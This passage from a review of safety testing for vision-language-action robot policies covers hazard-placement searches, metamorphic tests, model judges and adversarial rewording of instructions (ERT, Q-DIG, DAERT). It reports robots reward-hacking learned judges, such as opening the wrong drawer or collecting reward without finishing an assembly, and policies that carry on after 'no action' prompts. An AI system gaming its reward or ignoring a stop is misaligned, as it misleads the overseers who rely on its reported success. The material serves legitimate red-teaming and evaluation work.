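The automatic search starts by running the policy under test in this scene. For a collision rule, the program then finds the point on the gripper's path nearest to the hazard, and for a grasping rule, it finds the nearest place where the gripper closed. It moves the hazard 1 cm towards that point and runs the policy again. If the move would push the hazard into another object, the program halves the step.

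For example, if the gripper passes just to the left of a wine bottle, RedVLA moves the bottle 1 cm to the left for the next run. The search ends at the first violation or after ten iterations, so the bottle can move only about 10 cm in total. Eva-VLA's CMA-ES search tried 500 settings because it had to find which changes mattered. RedVLA uses preset rules for the direction of each change, and it needs no access to the policy's internals.

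### What the search found

The table shows how often each policy broke the target rule. The first two result columns give the rate for a single run, before and after the search moved the hazard. The third gives the share of searches that produced a violation within ten iterations, and the last gives the share of all trials in which the robot both completed the task and broke the rule.

| Policy | Single run before search | Single run after search | Search of up to ten iterations | Task completed, rule broken |
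|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 38.7% | 45.9% | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.9% | 70.5% | 90.5% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 42.2% | 64.3% | 89.9% | 49.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 43.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% | 48.1% |
| π0 | 56.7% | 57.8% | 93.2% | 57.6% |
| π0.5 | 57.0% | 59.3% | 95.5% | 63.6% |

Instant harms were the easiest to cause, with an average violation rate above 95%. Zhang and colleagues put the average for conditional harms at 66.1%, although the results they list for each group of scenes average about 77%. Most of the gap between instant and conditional harms comes from OpenVLA, which averaged about 26% on conditional harms, while the other five policies averaged about 87%. OpenVLA is weak at long tasks, and a robot that can't turn on the stove can't set fire to a book on it. A low violation rate can therefore result from incompetence, so testers should report it alongside the success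 rate.

The conditional results are also based on only 14 of the 135 scenes. The overall averages weight the ten groups equally, even though some have three scenes and one has 35.

### How much the search itself contributed

The high rates in the third column come partly from repetition. π0.5 broke the rule in 57.0% of single runs before the search had moved anything. When Zhang and colleagues ran it five times in each of these starting scenes, at least one run broke the rule in 80.4% of them. Ten runs per scene would presumably have raised that rate further, still without an optimizer.

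Moving the hazard raised the single-run rate by 22 to 26 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and the two VLA-Adapter models, but by only 1 to 2 points for π0 and π0.5. The annotators' trial policy may have resembled π0 and π0.5, in which case the starting scenes already suited them. The search stops at the first violation, and the fall from 95.5% to 59.3% for π0.5 suggests that some of the positions it reports led to a violation only by chance.

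In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started the search on π0 from random positions, and it found fewer violations than when it started from the annotators' positions. Turning the hazard to a random angle made little difference. The hazard's starting position therefore matters a great deal, but the annotators did much of the work of choosing it. An equal-budget comparison would give random placement the same number of runs as RedVLA and include the annotators' trial runs in RedVLA's total.

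### Whether the harm was avoidable

Zhang and colleagues show that most violations happened while the robot was completing the task or at least attempting it. Policies broke the rule without touching any task-relevant object in only 1.3% to 3.4% of trials, which suggests that they had not simply collapsed. However, touching one relevant object is enough to count as an attempt. A robot that was working normally may also have had no safe way past the bottle, in which case hitting it would reveal little about the robot.

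Better evidence comes from 200 runs the team collected to train a safety monitor, in which π0 completed its task with a hazard present and broke no rule. Many of the scenes must therefore allow the task to be completed safely. π0.5 also avoided a violation in about 41% of its single runs after the search, although it may have failed at the task in some of them.

The case is weaker for some conditional harms. In the three scenes where the robot could damage household goods by heating them, none of the six policies ever completed the task. In one scene from another group, the annotator put a book where the moka pot normally stands, and the policy put the book on the lit stove. The policies in *LIBERO-PRO* similarly picked up whatever was in the usual place. The mistake is dangerous, but the annotators' judgement is the only evidence that a robot could have done these tasks safely. A stronger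 check would have a person steer the simulated arm through each scene, or use a motion planner given the hazard's location.

Like the share of failures in any guided search, the 95.5% does not estimate the rate of harm in everyday use. The annotators kept scenes in which a policy had already misbehaved, and some of these contain arrangements that are rare in real kitchens, such as a knife balanced on the rim of a bowl.

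### A monitor trained on the violations

The cases found by the search can still help prevent harm. Zhang and colleagues used them to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that estimates the risk at each step from π0's internal activity and stops the robot if the estimate crosses a threshold. Its training data came from 400 unsafe and 400 safe runs. Half of the safe runs had a hazard in the scene, so the network couldn't do well just by recognizing hazards such as knives.

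The guard reduced the violation rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on the tasks it was trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It also stopped some harmless runs, which lowered success in ordinary scenes by about 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 10 on new ones. RedVLA produced both the training and test cases, so the guard may do worse against other kinds of hazard. The guard also needs access to the model's internals.

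### Comparing related runs

RedVLA depends on people to write down each harm in advance. Metamorphic testing needs less of this because it checks whether two related runs differ as they should. For example, adding a can far from the target should hardly change the arm's path. If the path changes a lot, something may be wrong, even if nobody has defined the correct path.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five metamorphic relations on five VLAs. Replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an irrelevant object or changing the brightness should leave the robot's path nearly the same. Adding "don't" to the instruction should change the path substantially, and moving the target should shift it by about as far as the target moved.

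They measured the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

The team made five changed versions of each of 1,864 successful runs, for a total of 9,320. It compared three thresholds for the distance. Of the changed runs, 4,295 failed ordinary success checks.

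| Threshold | Runs that broke a relation | Of these, runs that passed the success check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 3,527 |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 1,991 |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 882 |

These counts largely reflect how Valle and colleagues chose the thresholds. They used about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had observed, so roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of distances would exceed the thresholds however good the robot was. They therefore call the violations "potential faults". A tester could set a more meaningful threshold by repeating the original test unchanged and measuring how much the path varies by chance.

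The path comparisons revealed problems that the success checks missed. Two experts described what went wrong in a sample of 192 failures. The success checks mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the path comparisons also caught collisions, jerky movements and needless detours. At the loosest threshold, adding an irrelevant object was the most revealing change in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

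An optimizer that used the path distance as its score would search for unusual movement, as Eva-VLA's does. A robot that swings wide to avoid a hand would therefore score as badly as one that swings into it. To test safety, a tester could instead write relations about harm, for example that the gripper must not speed up after a person's hand enters the scene.

### Vision-language models as judges

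A vision-language model can be used to assess from a recording whether the robot did what it should, so the tester doesn't have to write a rule for every task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly.

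The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on precise contact. This matters for safety because many injuries also depend on contact, and a video doesn't show how hard a gripper is pressing. Combining the three best judges by majority vote raised accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.78.

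Judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than most general models. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reported 77% to 86% accuracy at judging actions on three sets of recordings that its model had not trained on, but the model scored 0.63 on FailBench. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reported 90% on the paper's own simulated data, but the version in FailBench scored 0.50.

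*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of a robot type it had trained on. On robots and laboratories outside its training data, the judge separated successes from failures slightly less well than the model it was built from. A tester should therefore measure a judge's errors on the robot and tasks being tested. Newer models may do better than those in FailBench.

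The direction of the errors also varies. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 1,032 videos of simulated VLAs, half of which showed successes. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested a small open model as a substitute for a simulator's success check, and *OSCAR* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with human labels on 100 real clips. The table shows both kinds of error. The VISOR figures were calculated from the published precision and recall.

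| Source | Judge and task | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saurabh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, moving one object near another | 57% | 27% |
| Saurabh and colleagues | GPT-4.1, same task | 5% | 75% |
| Saurabh and colleagues | GPT-4.1, putting one object in another | 2% | 26% |
| *Keep or Roll Back?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, manipulation tasks | 24% | 18% |
| *OSCAR* | Vision-language model, real clips | 10% | 34% |

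The VISOR judges often missed slight collisions and unstable grasps, and they sometimes ignored mid-run events if the final scene looked right. Their confidence was nearly always high, even when they were wrong, so a tester couldn't use it to decide which verdicts to check.

### How an optimizer exploits a faulty judge

A judge's average accuracy can be misleading once an optimizer uses its verdicts, because the optimizer concentrates on the cases where the judge's errors favour the optimizer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CriticHack* by training a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned judge called Robometer watched each attempt and supplied the reward.

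Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points. When the simulator's measure of task completion supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The judge had looked reliable before training because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to guessing.

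In most of its early failures, the robot achieved almost nothing and got a low score. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much higher, so training turned some of the useless attempts into wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by editing the images before the judge scored them, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position. The robot could then no longer earn reward by moving the wrong object.

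In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut exploited a model judge, collecting more and more reward without ever completing the task.

Unlike a robot in training, a falsifier looks for runs that the judge marks as failures, so it will tend to collect false alarms. For a policy that fails in 1% of scenes, the Qwen judge's error rates imply that among 1,000 random runs it would correctly flag about 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly flag about 178 successes. Only 4% of the flagged runs would be real failures. An optimizer could make this worse by finding, for example, a camera angle from which every success looks like a failure.

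People can discard false alarms by watching the flagged runs. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because the search receives no reward for them and moves elsewhere. If a judge fails to detect a light collision, for example, the search isn't guided toward a worse one nearby.

Programmed rules have similar faults. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks. One checker counted a bottle that had fallen off the table as placed in a bin. A search for task failures that relied on this checker would avoid scenes where the robot knocks the bottle to the floor.

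A rule can also work as written and still count sensible behaviour as harmful. One of RedVLA's rules counts closing a cabinet with a knife inside as damage to the robot, though many people keep their knives in a closed drawer. Another counts any firm grasp of a knife as misuse, so a robot that carefully moved the knife out of its way would break the rule. An optimizer given these rules could fill its list of counterexamples with such behaviour.

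A tester working in simulation should use the simulator's own measurements to detect harm that depends on force, speed or distance, because they are more direct than a model's reading of a video. A model judge is more useful for dangers that depend on what objects are for, such as a fork in a microwave. Before the search starts, the tester can try each rule or judge on a few deliberately safe runs and a few deliberately dangerous ones.

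## Searching over instructions and generated tasks

Falsification tools for engines and aircraft assume that the requirement is fixed and that the inputs being varied are numbers, such as throttle settings. Neither assumption holds when a tester varies the instructions given to a robot in ordinary language. Instructions are not numbers, and each one brings its own requirement, so a score written for "put the plate in the microwave" can't be used for "open the drawer".

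Sentences also have no natural distance between them, so CMA-ES can't average two instructions as it can two cup positions. Moving a cup by 1 cm usually produces a similar run, but changing one word can reverse an instruction's meaning, as with "open the drawer" and "close the drawer". Instructions can also mean much the same thing while sharing almost no words, as with "open the drawer" and "grip the handle and pull it towards you".

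Researchers have mostly worked on these problems separately. Li and colleagues generate new tasks, each with its own requirement. Several other teams keep the task and its success check fixed and search only for wordings of the instruction that make the robot fail.

### Generating tasks that a robot can do

Li and colleagues start with a logical model of the robot's world, written in situation calculus, a formal language for describing how actions change a situation. Their kitchen contains bread, a plate, a microwave and a table. The model includes facts that never change, such as which objects fit on or inside which others, and facts that can change, such as where the bread is and whether the microwave door is open.

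The robot has four actions: putting one object on or in another, opening a door, closing a door and turning on an appliance. Each action has preconditions and effects. The robot can open the microwave, for example, only if the door is closed and the microwave is off. The model also covers indirect effects, so if the bread is on the plate and the robot puts the plate in the microwave, the bread is in the microwave too.

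A set of grammar rules combines the actions into longer tasks, including conditional ones such as "if the door is closed, open it". Many of the results are well formed but impossible. To filter them out, a program works backwards from the last action to find what must be true at the start. For "put the bread in the microwave, then close the door", the steps are:

1. Closing the door requires that the door is open and the microwave is off.
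2. Moving the bread changes neither the door nor the power, so both conditions must already hold before the robot moves the bread.
3. Putting the bread in the microwave also requires an open door, and the bread must not be inside already.
4. The task is therefore possible if the door starts open, the microwave is off and the bread is somewhere else.

If the robot has to close the door first, the program finds no starting situation that allows the task, because putting the bread inside requires an open door and the previous action has just closed it. The program discards this task. It also discards contradictory instructions such as "if no bread is detected, put the bread on the plate".

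The remaining tasks need starting scenes, and a task may be possible in more than one. The program can run every combination of task and scene, or use t-way coverage to choose a smaller set. Suppose the only action is moving the bread or the plate. There are eight valid combinations of object, starting place and destination, but three tests are enough to include each object, starting place and destination at least once.

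The table shows how the numbers grew when Li and colleagues extended the kitchen to eight objects. Depth is the maximum number of grammar rules used to build a task. "Put the bread on the table" uses three rules, one for the action and one for each object.

| Depth | Well-formed tasks | Achievable tasks | All task-scene combinations | Tests for 1-way coverage | Tests for 2-way coverage | Tests for 3-way coverage |
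|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 583 | 277 | 523 | 23 | 171 | 407 |
| 10 | 4,279 | 345 | 773 | 26 | 224 | 637 |

At depth 10, only 8.1% of the well-formed tasks were achievable. Without the filter, a tester drawing tasks at random would spend over 90% of rollouts on instructions no robot could carry out, and would record each one as a failure.

### Turning each task into a score

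The program then translates each task into STL. It first replaces every changeable fact with something the simulator can measure. A door counts as open if its angle exceeds 80 degrees, and one object counts as being on another if their surfaces are within 1 cm. The logical model predicts which facts should be true after each action. For a task with two actions, the requirement has this form:

eventually (predicted state after action 1, and then eventually (predicted state after action 2))

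Each "eventually" has a time limit. If a conditional task allows several sequences of actions, the program joins their formulas with "or". An optimizer then varies the details that the logical model leaves open, such as exactly where on the table the bread lies, searching for a score below zero.

The predicted state includes every changeable fact in the model, not only the ones the task is meant to change. If the robot opens the microwave but knocks the plate onto the floor, the plate is no longer on the table, so the run violates the requirement. The translation therefore detects some side effects that an ordinary success check would miss. It doesn't detect the robot hitting a person's hand, because the model has no facts about hands.

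Including every fact also makes the scale problem worse. Suppose the task is to open the microwave while the plate stays on the table. The plate touches the table, so its distance is zero and its margin is 0.01 m. The door's margin is 15 if it swings to 95 degrees and 1 if it reaches only 81. The score is the smallest margin, which is 0.01 in both runs. Unless the tester rescales the margins, nearly every successful run will have the same score, and the score will give the optimizer little more information than a pass or a fail would.

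### What the test of GR00T found

Li and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. They used depth 4, which allows only single actions, and ran all 25 combinations of task and scene. The search could try up to five concrete scenes for each combination.

GR00T failed in 22 of the 25 combinations in a single iteration of the search. In one counterexample, it failed to pick up an apple it was supposed to put in a drawer. In another, it couldn't open the microwave. Both are task failures that would probably have harmed nobody.

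These results are informative about GR00T N1.5 but provide very little evidence about the optimizer. An optimizer has no earlier scores to learn from when it chooses its first test, so random scenes would probably have exposed most of the same failures. The experiment didn't test t-way selection either, because 25 combinations were few enough to run them all. The three combinations that passed are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the five scenes had been independent random draws, five clean runs would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 45%.

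A stronger policy would test the method better. When Kanwal and colleagues had GR00T N1.6 pick up objects, it failed in about 36% of random scenes, so on such tasks a search would more often have to learn from successful runs before finding a failure.

The method's filter also removes some of the most dangerous instructions. The robot may turn on the microwave only if everything inside is suitable for heating, so the program never generates the task "turn on the microwave" for a scene with a fork in the microwave. This is sensible for finding tasks the robot should complete. A tester looking for harm could instead generate scenes that violate the precondition and require that the microwave stay off.

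### Searching for wordings that make a robot fail

Li and colleagues vary the robot's task, but people can phrase the same request in many ways, and robot training data contains few of these phrasings. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, point out that LIBERO has one instruction per task, and that DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, has at most three per recording. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited several widely used datasets and found the same lack of variety. As a result, according to Zhan, Chen and colleagues, in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, policies can become tied to particular phrasings, with visual input overwhelming the instructions.

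*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ERT, an early method of searching for difficult wordings. ERT gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "turn off light", and asks for instructions that a person might give but that would challenge the robot. GPT-4o writes five sets, and ERT keeps the one whose instructions differ most from each other. The robot tries each instruction in simulation, and ERT adds the ones it failed to carry out to the next prompt as examples.

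Generating new wordings with a language model replaces the optimizer's numerical steps. The model's training lets it write sentences similar to the failed ones, so nobody has to define a distance between sentences. The success check stays the same because every wording is supposed to describe the same task.

Karnik and colleagues compared ERT's instructions with the original ones and with a baseline in which GPT-4o rephrased the originals. On the CALVIN benchmark, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded about 90% of the time with the original instructions, 67% with the rephrased ones and 53% with ERT's. On RLBench, whose training instructions follow templates, its success rate fell from 79% to 3% with ERT's instructions. OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76% of runs with the standard instruction and in 31% with ERT's.

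Feedback from failed runs accounts for only part of these drops. Karnik and colleagues generated the instructions for RLBench and OpenVLA in one round, without feedback, because the first wordings caused so many failures. On CALVIN, ERT's first-round instructions were already harder than plain rephrasings, and further rounds lowered the success rate again. Much of the effect therefore comes from asking the language model for difficult wordings without showing it the original ones. GR-1, a different policy, also often failed on instructions that ERT had selected using only 3D-Diffuser's results.

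In a separate test, Karnik and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour, which they defined as making objects fall off the table. 3D-Diffuser obeyed some explicit instructions to do this. It also knocked objects off after harmless instructions, such as "rotate the blue object by 10 degrees while keeping it in place". A filter that blocks dangerous instructions would not have stopped those runs. Karnik and colleagues illustrate the problem with four runs, which show that it can happen but not how often.

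### Looking for many styles of instruction

ERT can return many variations of the same awkward sentence. Q-DIG, a method from Srikanth and colleagues, addresses this with quality diversity search, which Zhao and colleagues applied to scene settings. Q-DIG sorts instructions into eight styles, including step-by-step instructions, uncommon vocabulary, slang, unnecessary adverbs and wordy reformulations. It keeps the best instruction found so far in each style.

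In each round, Q-DIG picks a stored instruction and prompts GPT-4o to rewrite it in a chosen style, using a picture of the scene. The robot then tries each new instruction several times, and a language model classifies its style. Q-DIG stores the new instruction if the collection has none in that style or if it scores higher than the one already there.

The score for a wording is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of its runs that fail. Multiplying by four makes the score range from 0 to 1. A wording that fails half the time then scores 1, one that fails 95% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always fails scores 0. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because a wording that always fails may no longer describe the task. If a wording sometimes works, it must give the robot enough information.

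Like Zhao and colleagues' score for scenes, this score is zero when every run fails, so Q-DIG can miss an ordinary instruction that the robot never follows. In one collection of instructions for putting a bowl on a cabinet, the lowest score was 0.64, which could mean a failure rate of either 20% or 80%.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the method mainly on LIBERO's Goal tasks, which all share one scene. They found that policies could solve the tasks in other LIBERO task groups from the images alone, as Fei and colleagues' tests had also suggested.

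The table shows how often three policies failed before any retraining. Each rate for reworded instructions comes from 1,000 runs, with two wordings for each of the ten tasks.

| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6% | 3.2% | 23.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 9.7% | 9.3% | 71.8% |
| ERT | 33.8% | 37.7% | 81.9% |
| Q-DIG | 36.1% | 32.5% | 66.3% |

For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the searched wordings caused failures about three and a half to four times as often as plain rephrasing did. GR00T already failed on most of the rephrased instructions, so ERT added little, and Q-DIG's wordings were slightly easier than plain rephrasing. In the experiments on scenes, too, search helped most where random failures were rare. These failure rates cover only the wordings each method produced, not the rollouts used to find them. They also rest on only 20 wordings per method,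 so the small differences between ERT and Q-DIG may be due to chance.

On LIBERO, Q-DIG covered 97% of the eight styles on average, compared with 36% for rephrasing and 33% for ERT. But only Q-DIG targeted those styles, so the comparison favoured it. On a measure of how much the wordings differed, which didn't depend on the styles, the three methods were within two percentage points of each other.

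### Training a model to write the instructions

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write difficult instructions by rewarding it whenever the robot fails. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) observe that the trained model may then repeat one successful trick. Their method, DAERT, trains the model to spread its choices over many effective instructions instead of settling on the most rewarding one.

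DAERT's instructions reduced the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%. Tong and colleagues tested π0 and OpenVLA, both older than the best current policies. The drop is much larger than Q-DIG's, but DAERT rewards failure itself, while Q-DIG avoids wordings that always fail. Like the results of a guided search over scenes, the 5.85% figure doesn't estimate how often a robot would misunderstand its owner.

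π0.5 was not among the policies that DAERT attacked. Failure First, a website that summarizes research papers, explains that Tong and colleagues excluded it because it completed tasks even when it received "no action" prompts. A search for harmful rewording would give such a policy an excellent result, since no wording could make it fail. But a robot that carries on whatever it hears may also carry on when someone tells it to stop. Testers therefore need some instructions for which the correct response is to do nothing.

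*SABER* describes a trained attacker that makes small edits to an instruction, such as changing a few characters or words. Its goals include making the robot fail its task, take more steps and break more constraints. Rewarding the attacker for broken constraints brings the search closer to finding physical harm, if breaking those constraints is dangerous.

### Whether a reworded instruction still describes the task

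A reworded instruction is a valid counterexample only if it still describes the same task. Otherwise, the robot may do exactly what it was told and still fail the original success check. The three main methods guard against this in different ways.

| Method | How it keeps the meaning |
|---|---|
| ERT | The prompt includes the task name and a picture of the scene |
| Q-DIG | The prompt includes a picture and an earlier instruction, and the score favours wordings that sometimes succeed |
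| DAERT | Filters check the format, the similarity to the original instruction and the length |

ERT relies entirely on the language model to follow its prompt. Karnik and colleagues list "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" among the hardest wordings. They list it as an instruction for pushing an object into the drawer, but discuss it as one for opening the drawer. If the list is right, a robot that obeyed the sentence would fail the check, and some of the 93% failure rate for that wording would be the tester's mistake.

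DAERT has the most explicit safeguards. According to Failure First's summary, DAERT rejects instructions with stray symbols or more than 50 words. A language model also compares each new instruction with the original, and the similarity score must be at least 0.6. One accepted rewording of "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" adds requirements to orient the carton correctly and not to disturb other objects.

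The test is still fair with the added demands, because the longer instruction also requires the milk to end up in the basket. If the milk doesn't end up there, the robot has failed under either wording. Rewordings that drop or change part of the task, such as "pick up the milk carton", can make the test unfair. A similarity score doesn't show whether a rewording added a demand or removed one, and it may also be high for two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right".

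Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 people to judge how human-like the instructions were. Q-DIG's instructions had the best mean rank, 1.67 out of 3, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT. They also scored about one point higher than ERT's on a seven-point scale, but the difference from plain rephrasing was not statistically significant. These results suggest that people might say such things, but they don't show that each instruction describes its task, because an instruction can sound natural and still describe a different task.

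After Srikanth and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on some of Q-DIG's wordings, its success rate on others rose from 63.9% to 88.9%. This improvement doesn't show that the wordings describe their tasks well either, because a policy can learn to associate almost any sentence with a task, even one that describes it badly. A more direct check would be to show people the instruction and the scene without the task name, and ask what they would do. If most of them chose a different task, the tester could discard the wording before running the robot.

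### Stress-testing language-model planners

The prompt given to a planner based on a language model may include sensor readings, examples of good decisions and a description of how cautiously to act, as well as an instruction. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for changes to these prompts that make a planner unreliable. Their main example is a simulated highway driver that can accelerate, slow down, merge left, merge right or do nothing. They also tested a lunar lander and a robot moving through a crowd.

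The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes the prompt step by step. It can choose a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove any of four kinds of sensor data, add noise, remove the examples or shuffle the details. If at least one kind of sensor data must remain, there are 15 possible sets of sensors. The other four settings have two options each, which gives 15 × 2⁴, or 240, prompts.

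The planner answers each prompt five times, and the search scores how much the answers vary. One measure is entropy, which is 0 if all five answers agree and 1 if all five differ. If three answers are "accelerate" and two are "merge left", the entropy is about 0.42. A Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft software, then looks for sequences of changes that raise the score.

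Disagreement between answers indicates a planner's uncertainty rather than the danger of its actions. If all five of a planner's answers are to accelerate into the car ahead, the entropy is 0. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also tried a score based on how badly the chosen actions turn out in the simulator, which requires a way to estimate the outcome. Some disagreement is also reasonable, because no planner can determine whether it is safe to merge if the prompt no longer includes the other cars' positions.

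Their version omits a central part of Lee and colleagues' method, the preference for failures that require only likely disturbances. It treats each sensor as equally likely to be lost, although the tester could add a penalty for rare faults.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared searches of all 240 prompts with searches limited to about 60. They tested three small open models, and the most capable, Qwen 3.0 8B, gave the most consistent answers. Across the models, 45% of the prompts in the full search led to at least three different actions, compared with 43% to 45% in the limited searches. The researchers take this as evidence that a limited search is efficient. But a random sample of 60 prompts would also have about the same share as the full set, so this measure doesn't show that the tree search helped.

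With only 240 prompts, the tester can run them all. Doing so in 20 situations takes 24,000 answers, which the team estimates can cost $100 or more. Each answer needs only a call to the language model, not a complete simulated run. Guiding the search would be more useful for planners that control a whole household task, because the tester would have to simulate the rest of the task to see whether a bad decision led to harm.

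### How the cost grows

The number of possible tests multiplies when a tester varies tasks, wordings and scenes together. At depth 10, two-way coverage of Li and colleagues' kitchen requires 224 combinations of task and scene. Running each combination five times would take about eight hours (1,120 rollouts) at VLATest's average of 27 seconds per simulation. Three-way coverage requires nearly three times as many tests, only 18% fewer than running every combination.

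Searching over wording as well requires far more rollouts. On LIBERO, Q-DIG ran for six rounds, or twelve when the policy was π0.5, with ten instructions in each round. The scores in its published example are consistent with ten rollouts per instruction, so six rounds would take about 600 rollouts per task. All 224 combinations would take about 134,000 rollouts, or six weeks on one simulator. Srikanth and colleagues name the resources needed for rollouts as a main limitation and suggest using a surrogate model to predict which instructions will fail. For now, a tester could search for difficult instruction styles on a few tasks and try one or two of them on the rest.

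Long tasks are also hard to test because a robot can fail before it reaches the later steps. If it completes each step 90% of the time, it will finish a five-step task about 59% of the time and a ten-step task about 35% of the time. Random testing will find plenty of failures, but many will happen early, such as dropping the plate before the robot has to turn on the microwave, so the later steps get few tests.

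Li and colleagues' logical model offers a way around this because it predicts the situation after every action. A tester could start the simulator with the plate already in the microwave and test only the last step. But the robot's own earlier actions might leave the plate crooked or the door half open, so the tester should also save some intermediate states from successful runs and start tests from those.

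### Who writes the requirements

Searches over wording need no new requirements because they reuse the success check of an existing task. Li and colleagues' method generates a requirement for every new task, but someone must first build the logical model. That person has to specify which objects can go on or in which others, which means considering 56 ordered pairs for eight objects and 9,900 for 100. They also have to write the preconditions and effects of each action and decide how to measure every fact in the simulator.

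The translation is reliable because it starts from a structured task, not from free text. If a real user said "warm this up for me, but keep an eye on it", someone would have to decide what "this" refers to, how warm it should get and whether the robot may leave the room. Manganaris and colleagues say that removing such ambiguity is the first step in any formal method.

A language model could translate free-form instructions into STL, but none of the studies of robot instructions above measures how accurately a model does this. Small translation errors can make the test results wrong. Suppose a user says "put the plate in the microwave and keep the door closed", meaning that the door should stay closed afterwards. If the model writes "always closed" for the whole run, the robot can't complete the task without breaking the requirement, so every test will produce a false counterexample. If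 the model writes only "eventually closed", the robot can close the door, open it again and still pass.

Li and colleagues' backward calculation could catch the first error, since no sequence of actions puts a plate into a microwave whose door never opens. It wouldn't catch the second, because a requirement that is too weak can still be met. To catch that error, the tester could score the formula on a few recorded runs that people have already judged, including one in which the robot opens the door again at the end.

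## Tests on physical robots and in learned video simulators

Most of these searches ran in simulation, so their counterexamples are predictions about what a physical robot would do. Checking them on a real robot is slow. At three minutes per trial, the 500 settings in one Eva-VLA search would occupy an arm for 25 hours, not counting the time needed to reset the objects. Trials can also be dangerous, for example when the predicted failure is a knife swinging towards a person's hand. Researchers have therefore run few physical trials, and some have looked for substitutes.

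### Hardware trials in the search studies

Liu and colleagues tested Eva-VLA's three kinds of change (rotated objects, extreme lighting and images on the table) on an AgileX Piper arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. Each kind of change had its own task, in which the arm had to put one object into another, and the team first collected 50 undisturbed runs of each task. All three changes caused failures, often with the same jerky movements as in simulation, but the paper's main text doesn't give a failure rate. These results support the claim that such changes can disrupt a real arm. To support the stronger claim that a particular counterexample recurs on the real arm, a tester would have to rebuild the exact scene that CMA-ES found.

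Zhang and colleagues tested hazards like RedVLA's on Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The robots had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and without hazards they succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team then laid a knife on the target object and stood cups in the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife in two of the tasks and knocked over cups in two. They behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

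Ten trials leave the true violation rate uncertain. Nine violations, for example, are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even 55% would be alarming if the robot could have avoided the harm, but a robot told to pick up a pear with a knife lying on it may be unable to avoid touching the knife. The cups are a fairer test if the arm had room to go around them. A person could also have chosen these placements without a search, so the trials don't show what the search adds on hardware.

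Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD in simulation and on a physical arm. Their agent suits hardware because it searches mostly in its learned map instead of running new trials. However, their comparison with vision-language models covers both simulation and the physical arm, so it doesn't show how well the map worked on the arm alone.

### Whether training on simulated failures helps a real robot

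Zhao and colleagues tested on a physical robot whether training on Q-DEG's scenes improves reliability. They built simulated copies of two tasks for a Kinova arm, which had to reach for a bowl at the centre of the table or one next to a plate. They trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations per task. They then used random changes, plain CMA-ES and Q-DEG to find difficult scenes, with 832 simulated rollouts for each method, and trained a separate copy of the model on its successful runs in each method's scenes. A fourth copy received the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

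Each of the four models had 20 physical trials per task, 160 in total. A trial counted as a success if the gripper moved around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The copy trained on Q-DEG's scenes reached the bowl more consistently than the others, which often ended at the same wrong spots. However, with 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two models have to differ by roughly 30 points on a task before chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

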